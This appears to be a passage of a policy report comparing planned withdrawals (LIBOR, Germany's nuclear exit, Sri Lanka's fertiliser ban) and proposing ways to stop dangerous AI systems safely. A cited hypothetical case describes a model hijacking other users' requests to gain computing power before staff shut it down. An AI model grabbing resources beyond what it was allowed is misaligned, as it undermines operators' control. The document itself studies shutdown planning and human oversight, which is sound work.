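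Most contracts had terms for losing LIBOR for a few days but not for losing it permanently. Parties to a derivative (a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) were supposed to ask banks for quotes, but the contract didn't specify what anyone owed if the banks refused. Many business loans would have switched to a much higher rate. The rates on many bonds would have frozen at the last published value of LIBOR. If a $100 million bond had frozen at 0.2 percent and market rates had then risen to 5 percent, its owners would have lost $4.8 million a year in interest. Changing the terms of such a bond generally required every owner's consent.

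In June 2017, ARRC chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) as the successor to dollar LIBOR. SOFR measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt and is based on a large volume of real transactions. Groups in other countries chose successors for their own currencies, such as SONIA for sterling.

US authorities warned as early as 2013 that banks might abandon LIBOR. Most firms didn't take this seriously until July 2017, when Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said he could not guarantee that LIBOR would exist after 2021.

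In November 2020, US regulators told banks to stop using dollar LIBOR in new contracts by the end of 2021, according to the New York Fed. The bank panel kept submitting figures until 30 June 2023, which gave some older contracts time to expire. If contracts lasted ten years and a tenth of them expired each year, an 18-month ban on new use would remove only 15 percent of them. A ban from July 2017 would have removed almost 60 percent. But SOFR wasn't published until April 2018, and regulators could hardly forbid LIBOR before lenders had a replacement.

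Contracts that would outlive LIBOR needed fallback clauses. In October 2020 ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, released a protocol that let firms adopt a standard replacement rate in their existing contracts with one another. For business loans, ARRC first offered a clause that had the lender and borrower agree on a new rate later. In 2020 it began recommending only clauses that named the replacement in advance, because they were easier to carry out.

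Some contracts had no workable fallback and no practical way to add one. Congress passed the LIBOR Act for these in March 2022, and the Federal Reserve then chose SOFR-based rates for them, as Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve Board adopts final rule implementing Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* explains. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Clears Hurdle for Up to $16 Trillion in Legacy Libor Deals* (2022) puts them at up to $16 trillion, about 8 percent of ARRC's $200 trillion. The Federal Reserve's rule also ensured that the change of rate wouldn't interrupt or end a contract, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed adopts final rule implementing Libor Act* (2022).

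American legislation could not fix contracts written under English law, so the FCA made LIBOR's administrator publish a "synthetic" version after the dollar panel closed. According to Baxter-Derrington's *Synthetic US dollar LIBOR to cease in September 2024*, this was a forward-looking version of SOFR plus a fixed amount. The fixed amount accounted for the risk that a bank would fail to repay, which LIBOR included and SOFR mostly leaves out. Old contracts could keep using a published rate called LIBOR, although banks no longer submitted figures for it.

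The FCA banned the synthetic rate from new contracts. It also warned that it would not keep the rate going for the convenience of firms that could have switched, according to The TRADE's *FCA confirms no chance of further Libor extension as September deadline approaches* (2024). Fifteen months after the panel closed, the final dollar settings ended on 30 September 2024, the date given in the FCA's *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024).

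ARRC concluded that the transition had avoided serious disruption and had taken billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. The committee was judging its own project, but widespread confusion over $200 trillion of contracts would have been hard to hide. LIBOR was also unusually easy to imitate because a formula could produce a tolerable substitute in seconds, whereas no formula can do that for a power station or a trained radiologist.

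### Germany's nuclear exit

To phase out nuclear power, Germany had to replace physical equipment. In 2001 its government and electricity companies agreed on how much more power each nuclear plant could generate, equivalent to a lifetime of about 32 years. Parliament put the agreement into law in April 2002, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a page from BASE, the federal nuclear waste regulator. The law also banned new plants.

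The plan didn't have lasting political support. In December 2010 a new government extended the older plants' lives by 8 years and the newer ones' by 14. The disaster at Japan's Fukushima plant happened three months later, and within days Germany suspended its seven oldest reactors. An eighth was already offline. In August 2011 parliament cancelled the extension, set a closing date for each remaining reactor and refused to let those eight restart, as BASE's *After Fukushima* recounts.

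Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year caused an energy crisis. After a test of the grid's resilience and a long dispute within the governing coalition, parliament let the reactors run until 15 April 2023. Kędzierski (2023), in *It is official*, notes that the extension was the only change the government made to the phase-out during the crisis.

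By the time Germany closed its last nuclear plants, it depended much less on nuclear power. Nuclear's share of electricity had fallen from almost 30 percent in 1995 to about 6 percent in 2022, while renewables had grown from about 5 percent to more than 46 percent, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2024). The final closure removed a little under 30 terawatt-hours a year. In the following 12 months, renewable output rose by more than that, and fossil fuel output fell by about 50 terawatt-hours. Germany became a net importer of electricity, but the authorities considered the risk of a large blackout very low, which they attributed largely to French nuclear plants returning to service after long shutdowns.

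These figures show that supply held up, but they don't measure the cost of the exit. If the three reactors had kept running, Germany could have burned less coal and gas or imported less power. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this comes from deaths caused by air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper had put the cost at about $12 billion, so the estimate is sensitive to the method.

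The effect on bills appears smaller. The consultancy Prognos estimated that keeping the reactors would have cut wholesale prices by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 1 percent of a household's bill. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry expected a larger effect once the economy recovered and demand rose. *An empirical estimate of the electricity supply curve from market outcomes* (Sánchez Canales, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that fuel prices caused most of the major shifts in supply in the German market from 2019 to 2024, while the nuclear exit played a comparatively minor part. The social cost can still be large, because electricity bills do not reflect deaths from air pollution.

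Emblemsvåg (2024), in *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?*, gives a much larger estimate, that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its existing nuclear plants. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues, in *Critical response to the scientific article*, object that he added €309 billion in subsidies to the €387 billion that owners had spent on renewables, although the subsidies helped pay for that spending. They compare this to a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of it from his parents, and concludes that the car costs €500. The objection seems correct, so the €600 billion estimate isn't usable.

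Many Germans now regret the exit. In March 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it a strategic mistake but also "irreversible" (Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz*, 2026). But three months later, former plant managers argued in a letter to the government that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Every plant is already being decommissioned, and a restart gets harder as that work continues. A government that isn't sure about leaving a system can keep the old equipment for a few years, at some expense, so that it can still reverse the decision.

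### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka imported more than 95 percent of its chemical fertiliser when it banned those imports in May 2021. According to *The ban overkill* (2021), published that month by the food policy research institute IFPRI, officials mainly justified the ban by a suspected link between heavy metals in fertiliser and a chronic kidney disease. The government also hoped to save foreign currency, which was already running short. IFPRI argued that the link to kidney disease still needed evidence, and warned that organic fertiliser was an imperfect substitute that would reduce farmers' output and income.

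Two months into Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser, 64 percent of farmers surveyed agreed that the country should move to fully organic farming, although over 90 percent used chemical fertiliser, according to *Organic fertiliser transition insights*. But Verité Research's *Organic Fertiliser Transition in Sri Lanka* (2021) reports that farmers expected a much smaller harvest because they lacked the knowledge and time to change their methods.

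Sri Lanka's imports of chemical fertiliser fell by more than 99 percent within four months, but organic fertiliser did not replace them. Its share never exceeded 4 percent, according to Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026), in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser*. Land & Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka’s financial crisis?* reports that farmers complained of sand and glass in the fertiliser the government supplied. More notice might not have been enough, because *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* found that the organic material the country had or could obtain couldn't replace chemical fertiliser nationally in any scenario considered.

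Sri Lanka's farming calendar briefly delayed the effects of the fertiliser ban. Farmers grow a smaller rice crop from May to August and a larger one from September to March, according to Global Press Journal. They still had some fertiliser in stock when the ban began, but it was running out by July. The government reversed the ban in November, amid protests, about two months after farmers had started sowing the larger crop. Rice yields that season fell by about 25 percent after accounting for the weather.

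Fertiliser imports stayed low even after Sri Lanka lifted its ban, because the country's foreign currency shortage had become a full economic crisis by 2022 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fertiliser prices worldwide. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the later damage came from the ban.

Ghose and colleagues dealt with this by comparing exporters of crops that need a lot of fertiliser, such as tea, with exporters of crops that need less. All of them went through the wider crisis, but exports from the firms most exposed to the ban fell by 35 percent relative to those from less exposed firms over the next four quarters. This is fairly strong evidence that the ban itself did harm. The comparison would mislead if the crisis had hurt fertiliser-intensive crops more for some other reason, such as a shortage of fuel for farm machinery.

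In a model of the economy run with and without the ban, the ban reduced average welfare by as much as a 7.3 percent cut in income would. Farmers lost the equivalent of 19.5 percent, while workers who could move to other jobs lost only 0.7 percent. Agricultural exports fell by $596 million, which worsened a currency shortage that had begun before the ban and that the ban was supposed to ease.

The model also suggests that small trials can be a poor guide to a national withdrawal. When every farmer loses fertiliser, farm wages fall and crop prices rise, which encourages farmers to grow more than they otherwise would. Wages and prices don't change when only one farmer loses it, so the drop in yields from a national shortage is 20 to 50 percent smaller than small field trials imply. However, the lower wages and higher food prices are themselves harmful. In banking, small trials could easily underestimate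 the harm of a national withdrawal, because customers can't switch banks if every bank fails at once.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Dollar LIBOR | German nuclear power | Sri Lankan fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Nearly 6 years after Bailey's warning | 21 years after the first law | Almost none |
| Substitute | SOFR | Renewables, fossil fuels and imports | Far too little organic fertiliser |
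| Limit on new dependence | No new contracts after 2021 | No new plants after 2002 | None before the full ban |
| Authority | Regulators and Congress | Parliament | Government |
| Bridge | Synthetic rate for 15 months | Three reactors for 3.5 extra months | Only what farmers had in stock |
| Result | No serious disruption | Secure supply, disputed costs | Failed harvest, reversal after about 7 months |

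Having a ready substitute probably mattered most to how these withdrawals turned out. Germany suspended seven reactors within days in 2011 and maintained its electricity supply because other power stations could generate more, although the extra pollution harmed people. Sri Lanka would have struggled to stop importing chemical fertiliser even with years of notice, because it had no way to produce enough organic fertiliser to replace it.

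Lead time was valuable mainly because it let people prepare a substitute, which they didn't always do. Banks largely wasted the four years between the first public warnings about LIBOR and Bailey's speech, then began preparing because they had a believable end date.

Germany limited new dependence on nuclear power by building no new reactors, so the final closure removed only about 6 percent of its electricity. Sri Lanka went straight to a total ban on fertiliser imports. When Ghose and colleagues used the model of its economy to simulate a 36 percent disruption to fertiliser supply, welfare fell by the equivalent of only about 0.2 percent of income. The full ban was less than three times as large but did more than 30 times as much harm. The two scenarios aren't fully comparable, since one is an import ban and the other a disruption to world trade, but a partial cut would almost certainly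 have been far safer.

Sri Lanka's government had enough authority to stop nearly all chemical fertilizer imports within months, but authority helps only if the plan is sound. Authority mattered more in the withdrawal of LIBOR, because thousands of firms would otherwise have waited for one another to move, and contracts that nobody could amend needed an act of Congress.

A temporary extension can undermine a deadline if people expect another one. The FCA reduced this risk by allowing the synthetic rate only in old contracts and refusing to prolong it. Germany kept only three reactors running and wrote the new closing date into law. Deadlines are harder to keep over longer periods. Germany completed its nuclear exit in 21 years despite one major reversal, but at Parker and Irvine's rate, phasing out one degree of cooling from solar geoengineering would take at least 50 years.

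Three cases can't show how much each of these factors contributed, especially since Sri Lanka was also much poorer than Germany and already short of foreign currency. They also leave out societies that wanted to abandon a system but never managed to, such as those that McKinnon considers locked in to fossil fuels. A planned exit is clearly possible, but these cases provide little evidence of how often one succeeds.

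In all three cases, it was also safe enough to keep the old system running for a few more weeks, which might not be true of a dangerous AI system. LIBOR stayed in use for about a decade after regulators recognised its weaknesses, and any kidney damage from fertiliser would have built up over years. Germany treated its oldest reactors as an urgent risk in 2011, but later safety tests found the country's plants highly robust, and nine other reactors kept their licences.

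## Keeping a safe way to stop: design, staging and governance

An off-ramp is a prepared and tested way to stop an AI system without unacceptable harm. An organisation needs one before it knows whether it will ever use it, because the system may turn out to be too dangerous to keep running while people build a replacement. In the shortfall model, a good off-ramp reduces the work people need after a stop, increases what staff, fallbacks and stocks can supply, or lets people start recovering sooner.

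### Stopping part of a system

An organisation can limit the damage by stopping only the part that has gone wrong. Suppose an organisation handles 100 units of work a week, 60 of them with AI, and fails if it handles fewer than 80. If it runs the AI as four separate functions of 15 units, each with its own permissions and off switch, it can stop any one of them and still handle 85. This takes more engineering, and four narrow systems may work less well than a single system with access to all the information. Separating the functions also doesn't help if all four run on the same model and that model is the danger.

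A reduced-service mode lowers the minimum instead. A hospital might read only urgent scans, or a bank might process only wages, benefits and small payments. If the organisation could lower its minimum from 80 units to 70, it would recover from a full stop in 12.5 weeks instead of 17.5, even with its decayed reserve and without hiring anyone. Other patients and customers would have to wait, and the postponed work would pile up.

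When a whole model stops, the organisation needs fallbacks that don't depend on the same model, cloud or supplier. Weistroffer (2026) studied such shared dependence for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. The research found that the same AI technology could expose financial firms to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the ECB advises firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies and prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions.

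Mapping dependencies costs fairly little, but keeping a second system connected and ready is expensive. EU clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, are already under pressure to use more cloud companies (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). The most essential services also need staff or software that can work without AI, in case all AI systems have to stop.

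*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a detailed early plan for partial stops. It recommends that developers prepare five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing some of its features, banning high-stakes uses, and shutting it down. In one hypothetical case, people use a company's AI agents to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of requests customers can make each hour, but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies.

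Under the plan, developers and safety-critical customers would also agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write it into their contract. O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawals to get harder as more products came to rely on a model. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before much depended on either. The plan applies only to models whose developer controls access, so it offers little protection against one that anyone can download.

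Much of the developers' part of this plan has since appeared in the AI Kill Switch Act and commercial tools, whether or not the paper inspired them. The customers' part has made less progress, since the bill doesn't require backups.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic also showed that the company had no way to block only foreign nationals. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that blocking a group might require identity checks, especially for people who use a model through another company's product.

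### Expanding only as fast as the fallback

An organisation could also limit how much work it gives to AI. In the example, the organisation's decayed reserve lets it stop at most 25 units at once, so a cap at that level would make an immediate stop harmless. But people would have to do 35 units of work that the AI now does, which would be expensive. No regulator is publicly known to require such a cap.

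A more flexible rule would let the cap rise as the organisation proved that it could cope without the AI. Suppose it wants to raise the AI's share from 25 units to 30. It would first switch the AI off completely and show that it could handle 85 units, five more than the minimum, because its staff would normally do five fewer after the expansion. If it managed only 82, it would have to train more people or improve its software before expanding.

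The drill would have to last long enough that staff couldn't put off the difficult work, as the South Korean chatbot users did for four days. It would also carry some risk. Changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38 percent of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025 (Tuominen, 2026, *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*), and switching an AI system off and on again is such a change. A sensible organisation would start with one branch, at a quiet time, with engineers standing by.

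Regulators already accept tests on live systems. The most important EU banks must hire "ethical hackers" to attack theirs at least once every three years, and Tuominen reports that supervisors have notified more than 80 banking groups that they will be tested. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a June 2026 financial conference, recommends frequent drills that include senior managers and go beyond theory or compliance.

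Regular work without AI would preserve skill between drills. If staff worked without it one day in twenty and got half as much done that day, the organisation would lose 2.5 percent of its output. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to think this practice is worth the lost output, but their estimates of how much skill doctors lose differ, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

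### Deciding who acts and who waits

A plan has to name someone who can order a stop. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined cases, a model begins returning unrelated answers at one in the morning because it is hijacking other users' requests to give itself more computing power. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the night team's leader checks the company's written plan and shuts down the model without waiting for them.

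Some factories let any worker on the production line halt it, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss this arrangement for AI. Giving workers this authority doesn't replace the work an AI system was doing, but it lets them stop a dangerous system sooner, and it has few drawbacks apart from false alarms. It works best when a halt does little harm. If hospitals would fail within hours of a shutdown, a company might let only a few trained people order a full shutdown and let many more order a partial restriction.

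A priority list sets out which services keep running when there isn't enough capacity for everyone. In the earlier example of three equal AI suppliers running at 80 percent of capacity, the failure of one would leave the other two a sixth short of total demand, so some customers would go without. Without a list, the capacity will probably go to the customers who reconnect fastest or pay most, and these may not include hospitals.

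O'Brien and colleagues suggested keeping a restricted model available to approved essential users. This helps only when the danger comes from other customers rather than from the model itself. In their night-time case, the approved users keep receiving unrelated answers to about 15 percent of their requests until the full shutdown. In another case, the company rejects the idea because attackers might break into the approved accounts. An essential service therefore needs both approved access and a fallback that doesn't use the model.

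| Measure | What it changes after a stop | Main cost | Proposed or required by | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable functions | Less AI work stops | Engineering, weaker coordination | O'Brien and colleagues, in part | Sound logic, little testing |
| Reduced-service mode | Less work is needed | Delays for customers | O'Brien and colleagues, in part | Good, from power grids |
| Independent fallbacks | More work from fallbacks | Idle systems and staff | ECB advice | Strong, from past outages |
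| Cap on the AI's share | People keep more of the work | Lost savings | Nobody, for AI | Models only |
| Shutdown drills | Weak fallbacks show up early | Lost output, risk of mishaps | EU law, in part | Good, from failed black starts |
| Practice without AI | More work from people | Lost output | *Human Resilience in the AI Era* | Mixed studies of skill |
| Named authority | Danger ends sooner | False alarms | O'Brien and colleagues, shutdown bills | Imagined cases |
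| Priority lists | Essential work comes first | Others wait longer | O'Brien and colleagues | Imagined cases |
| Funded reserves | People and stocks are ready | Money and training | US bank regulators, for bank failures | Fairly good, from 2023 |
| Wind-down plans | Replacements arrive faster | Staff time, upkeep | EU law, US bank regulators | Mixed |

### The EU's exit rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in effect since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. It covers information and communications technology in general, so its rules can apply to AI that a firm buys from outside.

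DORA, an EU regulation, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the quality of its service. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on that supplier for other critical work.

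The contract must also include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. This gives the customer more time to build a replacement. In the example with the decayed reserve, a transition period of 17.5 weeks would be just long enough to exit without harm.

These are the closest existing rules to a legally required exit route for AI, but many banks were far from ready when DORA arrived. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that 82 percent of the critical functions that large banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95 percent were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house. This means that about 78 percent of all the outsourced critical functions were hard or impossible both to move and to take back. The figures come from the end of 2023, cover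 all kinds of outsourcing, and combine "difficult" with "impossible", so they can't show how many services would have failed.

More recent evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 Tuominen, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that some banks were still behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. Meanwhile, cloud services grew from about 4 percent of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17 percent in 2025. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

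DORA also lets firms depend on a supplier they can't easily replace, as long as they have weighed the costs and benefits. Hundreds of firms might name the same alternative supplier in their exit plans, although that supplier couldn't serve them all.

Regulators are better placed than any single firm to notice this. Firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, which the authorities collected in April and May 2025. The authorities used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers that November, as Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* explains. Direct oversight of all 19 began in January 2026.

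At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers could also come under the same direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this possibility to banks' growing dependence on AI.

The supervisors' powers are modest. They can fine a critical supplier up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its remedies. The fines can run for at most six months, so the most a supplier could pay is less than two days' turnover, or about $100 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The supervisors can also recommend changes that would prevent a single point of failure, but they can't impose these fines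 on a supplier for rejecting them.

The mandatory transition period suits a customer who has found a better supplier, or one whose supplier is failing slowly, but it won't help if a government orders a dangerous model offline in 90 minutes. DORA's clause protects customers from losing the service. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to make exceptions to promises of continuous service, so that a developer would be free to cut it off and feel no pressure to put a dangerous model back online. A contract could contain both clauses by guaranteeing a transition in ordinary cases and allowing an immediate stop in an emergency, but every critical customer would then need a fallback that worked from the first hour.

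### Living wills for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to be able to close a large bank without interrupting the services that depended on it. In the United States, the biggest banks must submit resolution plans, known as living wills, that describe how they could fail in an orderly way. A dangerous AI supplier would pose a similar problem, because officials would want to stop its risky activity while keeping its customers' essential services running.

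Reviewing banks' resolution plans leads to fixes. US authorities examined the 2025 plans of the eight largest domestic banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). RegReport's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026) reports that four of the domestic banks had fixed weaknesses in their 2023 plans for winding down derivatives. But a plan can pass review and still fail in a crisis, so the bank failures of 2023 are better evidence of whether the plans work.

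Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. A review by the FSB (2023), a global body of financial authorities, concluded that the plan could have been carried out instead of the takeover. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the plan would probably still have required public money, but Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports that it would have required less than the takeover did.

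The plan might not have worked. It relied on making bondholders absorb losses, and *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025) recounts that US officials warned that doing this to American investors would have led to legal challenges. The Swiss authorities may have been right to prefer the takeover. Still, they had a written plan and chose another way out when the crisis came, and officials with a written plan for stopping an AI system might do the same. Unlike the Swiss, those officials might have no healthy rival to take over the work.

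The American failures that year exposed different weaknesses. Regulators hadn't considered the banks important enough for the strictest planning rules, so the banks that failed had the lightest requirements. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, ran Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as temporary "bridge banks" while it sought buyers. Customers kept withdrawing money and the banks lost value. Hill, the head of the FDIC, compares this to a melting ice cube.

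An AI supplier in a temporary wind-down could deteriorate in the same way. Customers would leave for rivals, and engineers would find other jobs just when the remaining customers needed them most. A wind-down plan would have to include money to keep key staff and allow for the supplier getting weaker every week.

A written list of a bank's key employees soon goes out of date, so Hill thinks it matters more that the bank can produce an accurate list on the day it fails. He also wants banks to be able to assemble very quickly the records a buyer needs. The equivalent test for AI would be to ask a hospital, without warning, to move its work to a fallback by the next morning.

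Hill has a reason to play down written plans, since he wants to reduce the burden on banks. He said in his *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC would drop or change requirements whose benefits didn't justify them. But his preference for demonstrated ability fits the evidence from Spain, where some black-start plants failed when engineers needed them.

The 2023 bank failures also support arranging staff and funding in advance. The FDIC took on $273 billion of emergency borrowing from the Federal Reserve and needed almost nine months to repay it. The penalty interest alone cost about $1 billion. The FDIC had a cheaper way to raise money but didn't use it until six months after the failures began. The agency now trains staff from its other divisions to help with a large failure, and a service that depends on AI would need a similar reserve of people.

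### Stop now or phase out?

Even with a good wind-down plan, phasing out a dangerous AI system protects the services that rely on it but prolongs the danger. If people care only about expected harm, they should stop the system at once when the expected harm of running it through the phase-out exceeds the extra harm of stopping abruptly.

Let *q* be the weekly chance of disaster, *T* the length of the phase-out in weeks, *D* the damage from the disaster, and *E* the extra harm of an abrupt stop. The rule is to stop at once if

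*q* × *T* × *D* > *E*.

Suppose that a phase-out takes 17.5 weeks, the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and an abrupt stop would do 25 units more than a phase-out. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent a week, the phase-out has an expected loss of

0.001 × 17.5 × 1,000 = 17.5 units.

This is less than 25, so a phase-out is better. At 0.2 percent a week, the expected loss is 35 units and people should stop at once. The two choices are equal at about 0.14 percent. (Multiplying slightly overstates the losses, because the disaster can happen only once. The exact figures are 17.4 and 34.4.)

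The example assumes that an abrupt stop removes the danger completely, that the phase-out goes to plan, and that people can measure a disaster and a failed service in the same units. It also makes the important assumption that the danger stays constant until the last day. In the phase-out described earlier, the organisation removes 25 of its 60 units of AI work immediately and the rest at 2 units a week. The AI does an average of 17.5 units during the phase-out, or 29 percent of its normal work.

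If the danger shrinks as the model does less work, a weekly chance that starts at 0.2 percent produces an expected loss of about 10 units instead of 35, and phasing out becomes the better choice. The danger might shrink this way for a model that occasionally makes disastrous mistakes, because it would make fewer of them with less to do, but it wouldn't for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since one remaining user might be enough.

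The size of the disaster matters even more. If the disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, a weekly chance of it above about 0.0014 percent justifies stopping at once. It would therefore be hard to defend phasing out a system gradually just to avoid disrupting payments if the system posed a credible threat of human extinction.

Nobody could reliably tell a weekly risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent. Suppose officials think there is a 90 percent chance that the true weekly risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The average is 0.19 percent, which gives an expected loss of about 33 units over the phase-out. If they had to make a final choice today, they should stop at once, even though they think the danger is probably low.

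But they could begin the phase-out, investigate for a week, and stop immediately if the danger turned out to be high. If the investigation were sure to settle the question, the expected loss would be

0.9 × 17.5 + 0.1 × (10 + 25) ≈ 19 units.

The 10 is the expected loss from one week at the higher risk, and the 25 is the extra harm of the abrupt stop that would follow. Taking a week to investigate is better than stopping on the first day, which would cause a harm of 25. It works only if investigators can find the answer quickly and officials are willing to act on it, because repeatedly extending the inquiry by a week amounts to a slow phase-out.

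### Who pays for preparation

Preparation makes both a phase-out and an abrupt stop less harmful. With the healthy reserve from the earlier example, the organisation would need only 4 weeks to phase out its AI. An abrupt stop would leave 40 units of essential work undone instead of about 306. If the extra harm of an abrupt stop falls in the same proportion, it drops from 25 units to about 3.3.

| | Decayed reserve | Healthy reserve |
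|---|---|---|
| Length of phase-out | 17.5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Expected loss during phase-out, at 0.1% a week | 17.5 | 4 |
| Expected loss during phase-out, at 0.2% a week | 35 | 8 |
| Extra harm of an abrupt stop | 25 | 3.3 |
| Weekly risk above which to stop at once | 0.14% | 0.08% |

The prepared organisation should stop at once in both cases, because a sudden stop now does it little harm. At a weekly risk of 0.1 percent, the best available choice results in a loss of 3.3 units instead of 17.5.

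That saving matters only if a lasting stop becomes necessary. If the chance is 5 percent a year, preparation is worth about 0.7 units a year. If it costs 0.3 units a year, preparation is clearly worthwhile for society. But if customers and patients would bear four fifths of the harm, the firm's share of the benefit is only 0.14 units, so it is better off doing nothing. A rival that skips the preparation can also charge less.

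An official who follows the rule may make this worse. At 0.1 percent a week, the official would tell the prepared firm to stop today and give the unprepared one 17.5 weeks. The firm that saved money on its fallback would then keep running its AI for four months, and might take its rival's customers during that time. Firms that expect this have a reason to stay unprepared. The official could weaken that incentive by charging the unprepared firm for the extra time, but the charge would have to exceed what the firm had saved.

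AI developers face similar pressure. O'Brien and colleagues feared that a careful company would lose money and reputation by withdrawing a dangerous model while less careful rivals carried on. They briefly suggested that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would compensate a company that had to withdraw its model, and rules would stop others from free-riding. This might make developers more willing to withdraw a dangerous model, but it wouldn't by itself help a hospital that relied on the model and had no fallback.

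A legal requirement to keep a safe way to stop removes much of the competitive disadvantage of doing so, because every firm has to pay for it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes such a requirement on financial firms, although enforcement is uneven if some banks are still catching up. DORA does not cover hospitals or power companies, so they need their own rules.

The FDIC is working on a reward instead. Large banks would pay lower deposit insurance fees if they showed that they could quickly assemble the records a buyer needs or give the agency access to their systems and outside suppliers, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). A government could do the same for AI by charging firms a fee for using it in essential services and reducing the fee for those that pass an unannounced shutdown drill. The fees could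 fund reserve staff for the whole sector to share. But firms that each passed a drill with the same reserve staff could still fail if they all had to stop using AI at once, so the regulator would have to test several firms on the same day.
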